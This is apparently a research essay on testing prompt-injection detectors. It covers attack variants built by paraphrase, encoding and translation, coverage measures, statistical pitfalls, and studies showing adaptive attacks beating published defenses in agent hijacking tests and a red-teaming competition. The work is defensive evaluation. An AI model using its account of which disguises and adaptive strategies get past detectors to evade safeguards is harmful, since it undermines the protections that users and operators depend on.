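| Harmless security texts flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3, from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
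| DistilBERT, written for the test | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, from public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The retraining almost eliminated false alarms on texts like the new examples but left most of the others. The fall for DistilBERT on public prompts varied a great deal across the five training runs, so it could be due to chance. Using 100, 200 or 300 of the new texts instead of all 419 made no consistent difference on the public prompts. Shire and Kim did not test whether adding harmless examples from the public collections would have worked better.

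Testers who took harmless controls only from the first source would have concluded that the problem was solved. Testers therefore need harmless seeds that the developer did not write or generate, preferably from the application the detector will protect. They also need to apply the same operators to those seeds as to the attacks.

Detectors can catch attacks with few or no false alarms on such controls. In Liu's study, a detector from Horizon-Labs flagged none of the AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold, and it caught 82% of the injections with the threshold set for 1% false alarms. Its developers trained it on injections planted in documents and tool outputs, and Liu found no overlap between the sources of those examples and the test attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model, whose documentation mentions no such training, flagged 0.6% of the outputs and caught 69% of the injections.

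## What the variants cover and how to score them

PIGuard's results on NotInject did little to predict how often it would flag harmless tool outputs, and more texts of the same kind would not have helped. Similarly, a tester can make thousands of attack variants and still leave out the kind of change, or the kind of attack, that the detector fails on. Variants of the same attack also tend to pass or fail together, so thousands of them can provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

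### Four kinds of coverage

Tests can be thorough in one respect and thin in another:

| Coverage of | What it counts | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | kinds of change | paraphrases but no encoded text |
| Strength and combinations | how heavily an operator alters a text, and which operators the tester applies together | one typo per text, and never a typo in a translated text |
| Seeds | types of attack, their goals and the documents around them | direct injections only |
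| Detector behavior | the parts of the detector that the tests exercise | every variant triggers the same rule |

Heavier changes can reduce detection more, as Wang and colleagues found with text filters. A test with only light changes can therefore make a detector look better than it is.

A tester with 10 operators at three strengths each has 30 single changes. Applying two different operators in a row gives 10 × 9 × 3 × 3, or 810 possibilities, and applying three different operators gives 19,440. With 100 seeds, three-operator sequences produce nearly two million variants, so testers have to choose a sample. Software testers often cover every pair of settings instead of every full combination.

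*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a related measure for neural networks, input domain coverage. A separate model reduces each test input to a set of features, and the measure counts the combinations of those features that appear in the tests. It can be computed without access to the tested model's internals, so it would suit commercial detectors.

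### Many variants of a few seeds

A good variant keeps the goal of its seed, and usually the type of attack and the surrounding document as well. Five thousand variants of the request for a rhyming summary therefore won't show whether the detector misses planted requests to forward mail.

Similarly, rewording familiar attacks would not have exposed the weakness of Akhi's classifier on encoded text. To find it, a tester needed different seeds or an operator that changes the type of attack, such as one that encodes the text.

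### Why no list of changes is complete

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* that, in metamorphic testing generally, nobody can obtain all the properties that a program must satisfy. If so, a tester cannot list every change that preserves meaning, or calculate what percentage of those changes the variants cover.

In text, a writer can express the same request in any number of ways, and people keep inventing slang, codes and file formats. Whether a change preserves meaning also depends on the document and the reader. For example, only some models may be able to decode an encoded line. Catalogs based on real attacks are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues found eleven alterations in text messages, but these include only what users had tried by then, in four collections.

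Fu and colleagues propose a relative standard instead. The tester picks seeds by an existing criterion, such as how much code they run, and checks each one against at least k relations that differ in what they require of the outputs. In experiments on seven programs, test sets that scored higher on this standard usually detected more faults.

Under a strict reading of the standard, paraphrasing, misspelling and translation count only once, because all three require the verdict to stay the same. A hundred operators of this kind would give a k of only 1. Adding an operator that removes the planted line from the supplier's email, which must change the verdict, would raise k to 2.

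### How many relations a tester needs

An incomplete set of relations can still find most faults in some programs. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, studied five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, written for tasks such as multiplying matrices or packing knapsacks. Students with no practical testing experience received three hours of training, then had up to 90 minutes per program to write relations. Together they found 16 to 27 valid relations per program, 99 in all, which exposed three real bugs in two of the programs before the main experiment began.

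After correcting those bugs, the researchers made between 212 and 1,905 program mutants of each program and tried to detect them with about a thousand test inputs. They compared the relations with two benchmarks. One counted only crashes, and the other used the unaltered program as an oracle to check every output. The score for a set of relations is

(faults found with relations − faults found from crashes) / (faults found with the oracle − faults found from crashes).

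If crashes reveal 100 faults, the relations reveal 460 and the oracle reveals 500, the score is (460 − 100)/(500 − 100), or 0.9. On average, three to six relations were enough to reach 0.9, depending on the program. All the relations for a program together scored between 0.96 and 1.18. Scores could exceed 1 because the relations and the oracle used partly different test inputs.

The choice of relations still mattered. Of the 99 relations, 19 reached 0.9 on their own and 14 stayed below 0.1. Four assessors then grouped the relations they judged similar. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, relations drawn from different groups found significantly more faults, and did so more consistently, than the same number drawn at random. Liu and colleagues conclude that three to six diverse relations can match an oracle, but that range came from arbitrary sets of relations, not the sorted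 ones.

An example about polynomials shows why a few metamorphic relations can suffice. If a program should compute one polynomial but computes another, the two agree on at most as many inputs as the higher of their degrees, so almost any test reveals the fault. A detector's errors may be much more concentrated. It can handle every paraphrase correctly but fail on encoded text, in which case six paraphrase operators will not reveal the failure.

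The number therefore doesn't apply to detectors, but the advice to choose dissimilar relations probably does. Liu and colleagues also recommend that testers with different backgrounds write the relations. In Maiorano's study of the phrase filter, one model with one set of instructions wrote all 300 paraphrases. Maiorano suggests using several paraphrasers in future.

### Metamorphic coverage

The assessors judged diversity by intuition. Ba, Jiang and Rigger (2025), in *Metamorphic Coverage*, instead measure how differently a program handles the two inputs in a pair. If Cov(x) is the set of lines that the program runs on input x, the metamorphic coverage of a seed x₁ and its variant x₂ is

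(Cov(x₁) ∪ Cov(x₂)) − (Cov(x₁) ∩ Cov(x₂)).

This is the code that the program runs for one input in a pair but not the other. A test set's coverage combines this code from all its pairs.

One example is a function that should return the distance between two numbers. One line handles cases in which the first number is larger, and another handles the rest but wrongly adds 1. Swapping the numbers should not change the result, but the function returns 2 for (2, 3) and 1 for (3, 2), so this relation reveals the fault. Adding the same constant to both numbers should not change the result either, but checking (2, 3) against (3, 4) misses the fault because both pairs go through the faulty line and give 2.

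With suitable seeds, tests of either relation reach 100% ordinary line coverage. Metamorphic coverage distinguishes them because it includes both calculation lines for the swap and no lines for the added constant.

Ba and colleagues evaluated the measure on five metamorphic testing methods for database systems, a compiler and constraint solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. For 50 of 64 known bugs, the metamorphic coverage of the inputs that revealed the bug included at least one line that the developers later changed to fix it. On three programs, the measure's correlation with the number of bugs was between 0.78 and 0.94, compared with 0.71 to 0.86 for line coverage. Those correlations are partly a result of the method. The researchers compared test sets of different sizes in which every test revealed a bug, so larger sets had more bugs and more coverage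 almost automatically.

A practical trial gives better evidence, because tests generated for two database systems found 41% more bugs when guided by metamorphic coverage than when guided by ordinary code coverage. But a pair's score doesn't determine whether it will reveal a fault. Two inputs can run exactly the same lines and still reveal one, such as a number too large for the program to store. A pair can also score 100% if the seed runs all the code and the variant runs none.

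A tester could apply the idea directly to a rule-based detector by recording which patterns match the seed but not the variant. The idea is much less useful for a neural classifier, which runs essentially the same code on every text and distinguishes attacks from harmless texts by the numbers that code computes.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a testing tool for neural networks and a measure called neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. The paper reports that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of a test much better than code coverage does.

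The threshold greatly affects measured coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same outputs give 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. Full coverage can also be too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and notes that testers can still find unusual behavior after that.

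Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. Six of their eight models classified handwritten digits or small photographs, and the other two steered cars. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity. This gave them 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images in total.

Neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of images that fooled the model in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of the 64 results. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that these correlations don't show causation, and they don't call the measure useless, but they warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests.

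A newer measure, Neural Coverage, uses the spread of the neurons' outputs instead of a threshold. Kim and colleagues show that it can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. To avoid this, the measure's developers count only the inputs that raise it, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the measure by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

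The study by Harel-Canada and colleagues used only image and driving models, and neuron coverage might work differently for text detectors. Until someone shows that it does, a list of the operators, strengths and seed types used in a test is more informative than the percentage of neurons activated. Outsiders can also compile this list for commercial detectors, whose neurons they can't observe.

### Counting by variant and by seed

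Zheng and colleagues treat a seed and its variants together as the basic unit of a metamorphic test. A tester can score each variant separately or each group as a whole, and the two methods can give very different results.

Suppose there are N attack seeds, and seed i has mᵢ valid variants. The two scores are

violation rate = pairs in which the seed and variant break the relation / (m₁ + … + m_N)

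worst case per seed = seeds with at least one missed variant / N

For example, a detector catches 10 seeds in their original form. The tester makes five variants of each, and the detector misses 5 of the 50. The violation rate is 10%, but the worst case depends on where the misses fall:

| Distribution of the five misses | Violation rate | Worst case per seed |
|---|---|---|
| All on one seed | 5 of 50 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
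| One on each of five seeds | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

In the first case, the detector has trouble with one attack. In the second, half of the attacks have a wording that gets past it, which is much worse if attackers can try several wordings. Bassani and Sanchez reported both figures for typos, and the worst-case figure was clearly the higher of the two for Llama Guard 3 8B.

The worst case also rises with the number of variants, just as repeating an attack makes at least one success more likely, so testers have to report how many variants they made and use the same ones for every detector they compare.

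Invalid variants distort this score more than they distort the violation rate. Suppose 5% of the variants are no longer attacks, and a perfect detector correctly passes them. If the tester counts these passes as misses, the violation rate is 5%, but the worst case is about 23% with five variants per seed. A tester who reports the worst case should therefore manually check the variants that determine it.

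### Seeds missed from the start

Wang and colleagues counted missed variants only for the seeds that a detector caught, a method that can rank the worse of two detectors first. The table compares two hypothetical detectors on the same 100 attacks, with one variant per attack.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacks caught | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Variants missed among caught seeds | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
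| Seed and variant both caught | 81 of 100 | 19 of 100 |

B looks twice as robust as A by the rate in the second row, but it misses 80 attacks even when they aren't reworded. The rate still helps a developer see which operators are most effective against one detector. To compare detectors, the tester also needs the first and third rows.

The two rates also come from different seeds. B's 20 attacks may be the most obvious ones, which any detector would catch in most wordings. The tester could limit the comparison to attacks that both detectors caught, but that would leave at most 20 seeds.

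### Why 300 variants are not 300 independent tests

Results for variants of the same seed are usually related. A detector is likely to catch most paraphrases of an attack if it recognizes the attack's goal, and to miss most of them if it has had no exposure to that type of attack. A fifth paraphrase therefore adds less information than a new attack would.

Statisticians have the same problem in surveys that question several members of each household. They measure it with the design effect,

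1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of variants per seed and r is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same seed. The formula follows from the variance of a sum. If each result has variance σ², the sum of m independent results has variance mσ². Correlation adds rσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which makes the total

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r].

Dividing the number of variants by the design effect, which is the part in brackets, gives the number of independent tests that would be equally precise. With 60 seeds, five variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 300 variants are as precise as about 100 independent tests. That number would be 300 if the correlation were 0 and only 60, one for each seed, if it were 1.

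Making more variants of the same seeds soon stops helping. Variants of N seeds give at most as much information as N/r independent tests, where r is the correlation between results for variants of the same seed. If r is 0.5, the limit is 120 independent tests for 60 seeds, while 10,000 variants of 10 seeds give about as much information as 20. Extra trials are therefore usually more useful on new seeds.

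The 0.5 is only an illustration, and testers can estimate the correlation from their own results. In the earlier example with 10 seeds, the correlation is 1 if one seed accounts for all five misses, because all variants of the same seed then get the same verdict, so the 50 variants count as only 10 independent ones. If five seeds have one miss each, the correlation is close to zero.

### Significance tests that count every variant

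Maiorano used Fisher's exact test to compare the phrase filter's block rates on 60 original templates and their 300 paraphrases. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if rewording had no effect. It treats each paraphrase as a separate trial. The last column below shows the test result after dividing the paraphrase counts by a design effect of 3 and rounding to whole prompts.

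| Type of attack | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked | Published p-value | With a design effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and jailbreak | 4 of 20 | 5 of 100 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| System-prompt leakage | 2 of 8 | 0 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| All types | 6 of 60 | 5 of 300 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

After the correction, neither type is significant on its own at the usual 5% level, and the combined result is borderline. The real correlation could be lower than 0.5, but even a correlation of 0.2 would raise the p-value for injections and jailbreaks to about 0.07.

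The correction is rough because it ignores the link between each original and its own paraphrases, which a paired test could use to detect smaller differences. The filter is still weak, since most paraphrases of the attacks it had blocked got through, but the published p-values make the size of the drop look better established than it is.

Shire and Kim estimated the uncertainty in their main results with a bootstrap, which draws thousands of random samples from the test results and records how much the score varies. They sampled texts individually, but some of the texts are related, because GPT-4o-mini wrote three paraphrases of each seed for two types of attack that were rare in public datasets. Such generated texts make up 801 of the 2,070 injections in the main test. Treating related texts as independent probably makes the margins of error too narrow. Sampling each seed together with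 all its variants would avoid this, as would calculating one score per seed and analyzing those scores.

### Keeping seed families together

Related texts cause a different problem when developers split data into training and test sets. If they make the variants first and then split all the texts at random, nearly every test text will have a relative in the training set. If each seed has five variants and 80% of the texts are used for training, the probability that a test text has no relative there is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The detector can then recognize the family instead of the attack, so the score is a poor measure of how well it detects new attacks.

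Shire and Kim avoid this by assigning each seed, its paraphrases and its disguised versions to the same part of the data before training. They made their 405 disguised attacks from texts already in the test part, so the training data contains none of the originals. The same rule applies to the data used to choose a threshold, because a threshold tuned on texts related to the test texts would also look better than it is.

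Separating the families doesn't separate the operators. A detector may have learned a disguise from other attacks, so what a test measures depends on both:

| | Operators used in training | New operators |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds used in training | recall of known attacks | known attacks in a new disguise |
| New seeds | new attacks in a familiar disguise | new attacks in a new disguise |

The disguised attacks in PIDS-Bench belong in the lower left cell for the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained. A tester often can't tell which cell applies to a released detector, because its developers may have trained it on the same public attacks that supplied the seeds. A tester who writes new seeds knows the test belongs in the bottom row, but needs the developer's training records to find out whether the operators were also new to the detector.

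## Fixed variants and attackers who adapt

Even a test with new seeds and new operators is fixed before any attacker sees the detector. A real attacker can query the detector and adapt each attempt to its responses. The fourth premise of the argument for varied tests is that results on variants carry over to such attackers. Whether it holds depends on how much adapting helps them.

### Why catching every variant sets no upper bound

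The tester's variants are a small part of what an attacker could write, so a detector that catches them all may still miss other texts. Any variant the detector misses is a real gap, so the measured worst case is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

A large sample doesn't solve this problem. If a detector catches all 300 independent variants in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of variants made the same way. But an attacker doesn't choose texts at random. Suppose one rewording in 1,000 gets through. A random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of these, while an attacker who tries 5,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one. An attacker who learns from each response may need far fewer tries.

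### The US government's hijacking tests

In January 2025, a NIST unit now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model since replaced, against existing attacks and new ones developed for that model. The test, described in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The strongest new attack, developed by testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, succeeded 81% of the time.

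The testers developed the attacks on some of the user tasks in one workplace and measured success on others, so the 81% doesn't come from fitting attacks to particular tasks. The attacks also worked in the other three workplaces.

The same model had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. Comparing the two models on those attacks alone would have correctly shown an improvement, but it would not have revealed the 81%.

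CAISI also repeated its attacks. Across five harmful goals, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every case had a 57% chance of success and the attempts were independent, nearly all would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. Only 80% did, so some cases probably resisted almost every attempt. Repetition therefore seems to help an attacker mainly where an attack already works some of the time.

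### Twelve defenses tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defenses. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones.

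Four of the 12 defenses were detectors. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's classifier, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. An attack counted as a success only if it beat the whole system, not just the detector. The attacker could see each detector's score, which an outsider usually can't. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

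An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight defenses it tested. Ordinary attacks succeeded less often on the same agents with no defense.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort it would take. An operator therefore can't use their figures to estimate how many attackers would make that effort. They also followed each defense's original test procedure where possible, and warn that results may not be comparable across defenses.

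### The 2025 competition

A public competition held in late 2025 gives a better idea of how much effort a successful attack takes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% (about one in 200) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% (about one in 12) for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

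These rates don't translate directly into real-world risk. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which makes an attack easier. But most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer also hid what had happened. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants also chose their own targets, although most models faced a similar number of attackers.

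To study how far successes carried over, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first defeated:

- The 44 attacks in the set that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.
- Attacks that had defeated Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models but never on Claude Opus 4.5.

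A tester who takes seeds from attacks on weak systems can therefore greatly overestimate a strong system's security. Seeds that have defeated a strong system make a harder test, but they are rarer and take more work to find. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same one-way pattern and argues that security tests must keep changing because attackers do. Gray Swan, which organized the competition, has since repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

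### What an adaptive result depends on

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the defense. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same defenses against six automated attackers. Against a small Qwen model protected by PIGuard, the attackers' success rates ranged from 22.5% to 50%. The highest rate against MetaSecAlign on that model was 25%, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with a different setup.

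Attackers can also do better when they know how a defense works. Against MELON, which runs an agent a second time to check for planted instructions, Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without using details of the defense and 95% with them. However, more information doesn't always help. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their automated attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, and the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They explain that the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent was less likely to follow.

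In the same study, more rounds of rewriting modestly raised the success rate against PIGuard, from 26.0% after two rounds to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve.

The best available attacker also changes over time. In part of the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, human participants together succeeded in every scenario, while automated search succeeded in 69%. By July 2026, OpenAI had trained an automated attacker that outperformed human participants on scenarios from the competition (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). An unchanged defense that survived the best automated attack of 2025 might not survive this newer attacker.

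An attacker's failure is especially hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, describes an automated attacker that in most runs found no successful attack to learn from. The paper does not count these failures as evidence of robustness, because the attacker may have been too weak. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that both fixed and adaptive attacks rarely succeeded against its defense. That result is encouraging, but the defense's own developers ran the adaptive test, and they used only one method.

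### The case for fixed variants

Fixed variants avoid several of these problems. Every detector gets the same texts, so a difference in scores can't come from a more skilled or persistent attacker. The tests are also repeatable. The U.S. AI Safety Institute released its extended version of AgentDojo, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, so others can rerun the parts of its evaluation that use published attacks.

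Fixed variants are also much cheaper to run than adaptive attacks. He and colleagues ran their fixed attacks on 420 cases but their adaptive attacks on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have cost too much. With 40 cases, a single success changes the measured success rate by 2.5 percentage points. For the same money, a fixed test can cover far more attack types and documents, and can include the harmless texts needed to measure false alarms.

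The main advantage of fixed variants is that they make failures easier to diagnose, because each variant differs from its seed by a known change. A successful adaptive attack proves that the defense can fail, but the cause is often unclear because the attack may differ from every known attack in wording, length, format and apparent purpose.

These advantages make fixed variants a good tool for developers. An operator choosing between detectors also needs to know whether the best one on fixed tests will also be the best against a determined attacker.

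### Do the rankings agree?

Few studies test the same defenses with both fixed and adaptive attacks. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier prompt injection benchmarks, all of which use only fixed attacks, and offers a shared platform for running both kinds. The study by He and colleagues allows a direct comparison. The table shows average attack success rates for seven existing defenses, over five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. It leaves out the new defense the paper proposes.

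| Defense | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 4.5% | 14.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
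| No defense | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |

Of the seven defenses, PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate on fixed attacks and the highest on adaptive ones, with both models. Under adaptive attack, it did no better than no defense. MetaSecAlign ranked near the top in both tests. Sandwiching, which only repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, rose from fifth place on fixed attacks to second on adaptive ones.

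I ranked the seven defenses by these averages, once for fixed attacks and once for adaptive attacks. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.11 for Qwen and −0.07 for Llama, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Without PIGuard, the correlations rise to 0.78 and 0.49, so one exception can determine the result when there are so few defenses.

The size of the increase is less reliable than the ranking of the defenses within each column. He and colleagues chose the 40 adaptive cases from those in which a fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model, so these cases were easier to attack than the full 420. This doesn't affect the ranking, because all the defenses in a column faced the same cases.

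Ma and colleagues' results show closer agreement between fixed and adaptive attacks. They tested ten defenses on the same 389 cases with one fixed attack and one adaptive attacker. When the defenses are ranked by their published success rates under each attack, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model and 0.90 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

PIGuard was again the main exception. With GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack never succeeded against it, which tied it for first place, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time, which put it sixth. The rate against ProtectAI's classifier rose less, from 7.2% to 15.4%, so an operator choosing between the two detectors on the fixed result would have picked PIGuard, which did worse under adaptive attack.

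The high correlations come partly from including very weak defenses, which did badly in both tests. The adaptive attacker also had a small budget and sometimes did worse than the fixed attack. With no defense on GPT-4o-mini, for example, it succeeded 52% of the time, and the fixed attack 59%. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher rate is more relevant.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training models to resist attacks. On GPT-OSS-20B, their ranking also reversed between fixed tests and adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against the method that did better on fixed tests, compared with 37.0% against the other method.

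Dziemian and colleagues made a similar comparison for models instead of defenses. When they reran the 2,679 successful attacks as a fixed set, the models ranked in mostly the same order as in the live competition, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the weakest. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the fixed set came from the competition and contained more attacks on the models that had failed most often.

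Results on fixed attacks seem to predict results on adaptive attacks best for defenses that don't depend on recognizing an attack's wording. In the study by Ma and colleagues, attacks on CaMeL, which restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data, succeeded at most 1.8% of the time in both tests on all five models, but CaMeL also prevented agents from completing many ordinary tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups with an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only setup that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks used a check in the application's own code to examine each response before the user saw it.

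Detectors depend on the wording of an attack, so a good score on a fixed test is weaker evidence for them. But the fixed tests in the studies by He and Ma used only one to five attack templates. A systematic set of variants might have revealed PIGuard's weakness, but these studies can't show whether it would have. To find out, someone would have to rank the same detectors by their scores on a fixed list, on systematic variants and against an adaptive attacker, then check which of the first two rankings better matches the third.

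### Retesting after an update

Even if fixed variants don't predict adaptive attacks, they can serve as regression tests, which developers rerun after a change to check that nothing has stopped working. A developer can rerun both attack variants and harmless variants whenever a detector, its threshold or the model behind it changes.

The comparison should be made text by text, since totals can hide new failures. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attack variants through two versions of a detector:

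| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 870 | 30 |
| Old version missed | 35 | 65 |

The new version catches 905 attacks, up from 900, but it misses 30 that the old version caught. If 24 of those 30 are encoded texts, the developer can start by checking how the new version handles encoded text.

An update can make a model more robust to some attacks and less robust to others. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured jailbreaks, not injections, across three versions of Claude. The overall success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on an update to Fable 5. The update raised the success rate of one low-effort type of attack from 0.42% to 7.63%, but it lowered the rate for requests related to child safety under a more elaborate attack from 10.17% to 5.49%. An operator who relied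 on results for the previous version would have missed both changes.

The source of the attacks can bias such a comparison. In the rerun by Dziemian and colleagues, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the attacks were chosen because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none were chosen for working on Gemini 3 Pro, so the real improvement is probably smaller than the difference between these rates. Testers can reduce this bias by leaving out attacks developed against either version.

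A regression set also becomes less informative as models improve. Wallace and colleagues reran human-written attacks from the competition on GPT-5.6, and none succeeded. OpenAI's automated attacker, which could still adapt, succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts on the same kind of scenario. Other attackers might succeed more often, because OpenAI had used this attacker to help train GPT-5.6. Developers can keep a regression set useful by adding new successful adaptive attacks as seeds, with variants of each, and keeping some of them out of training.
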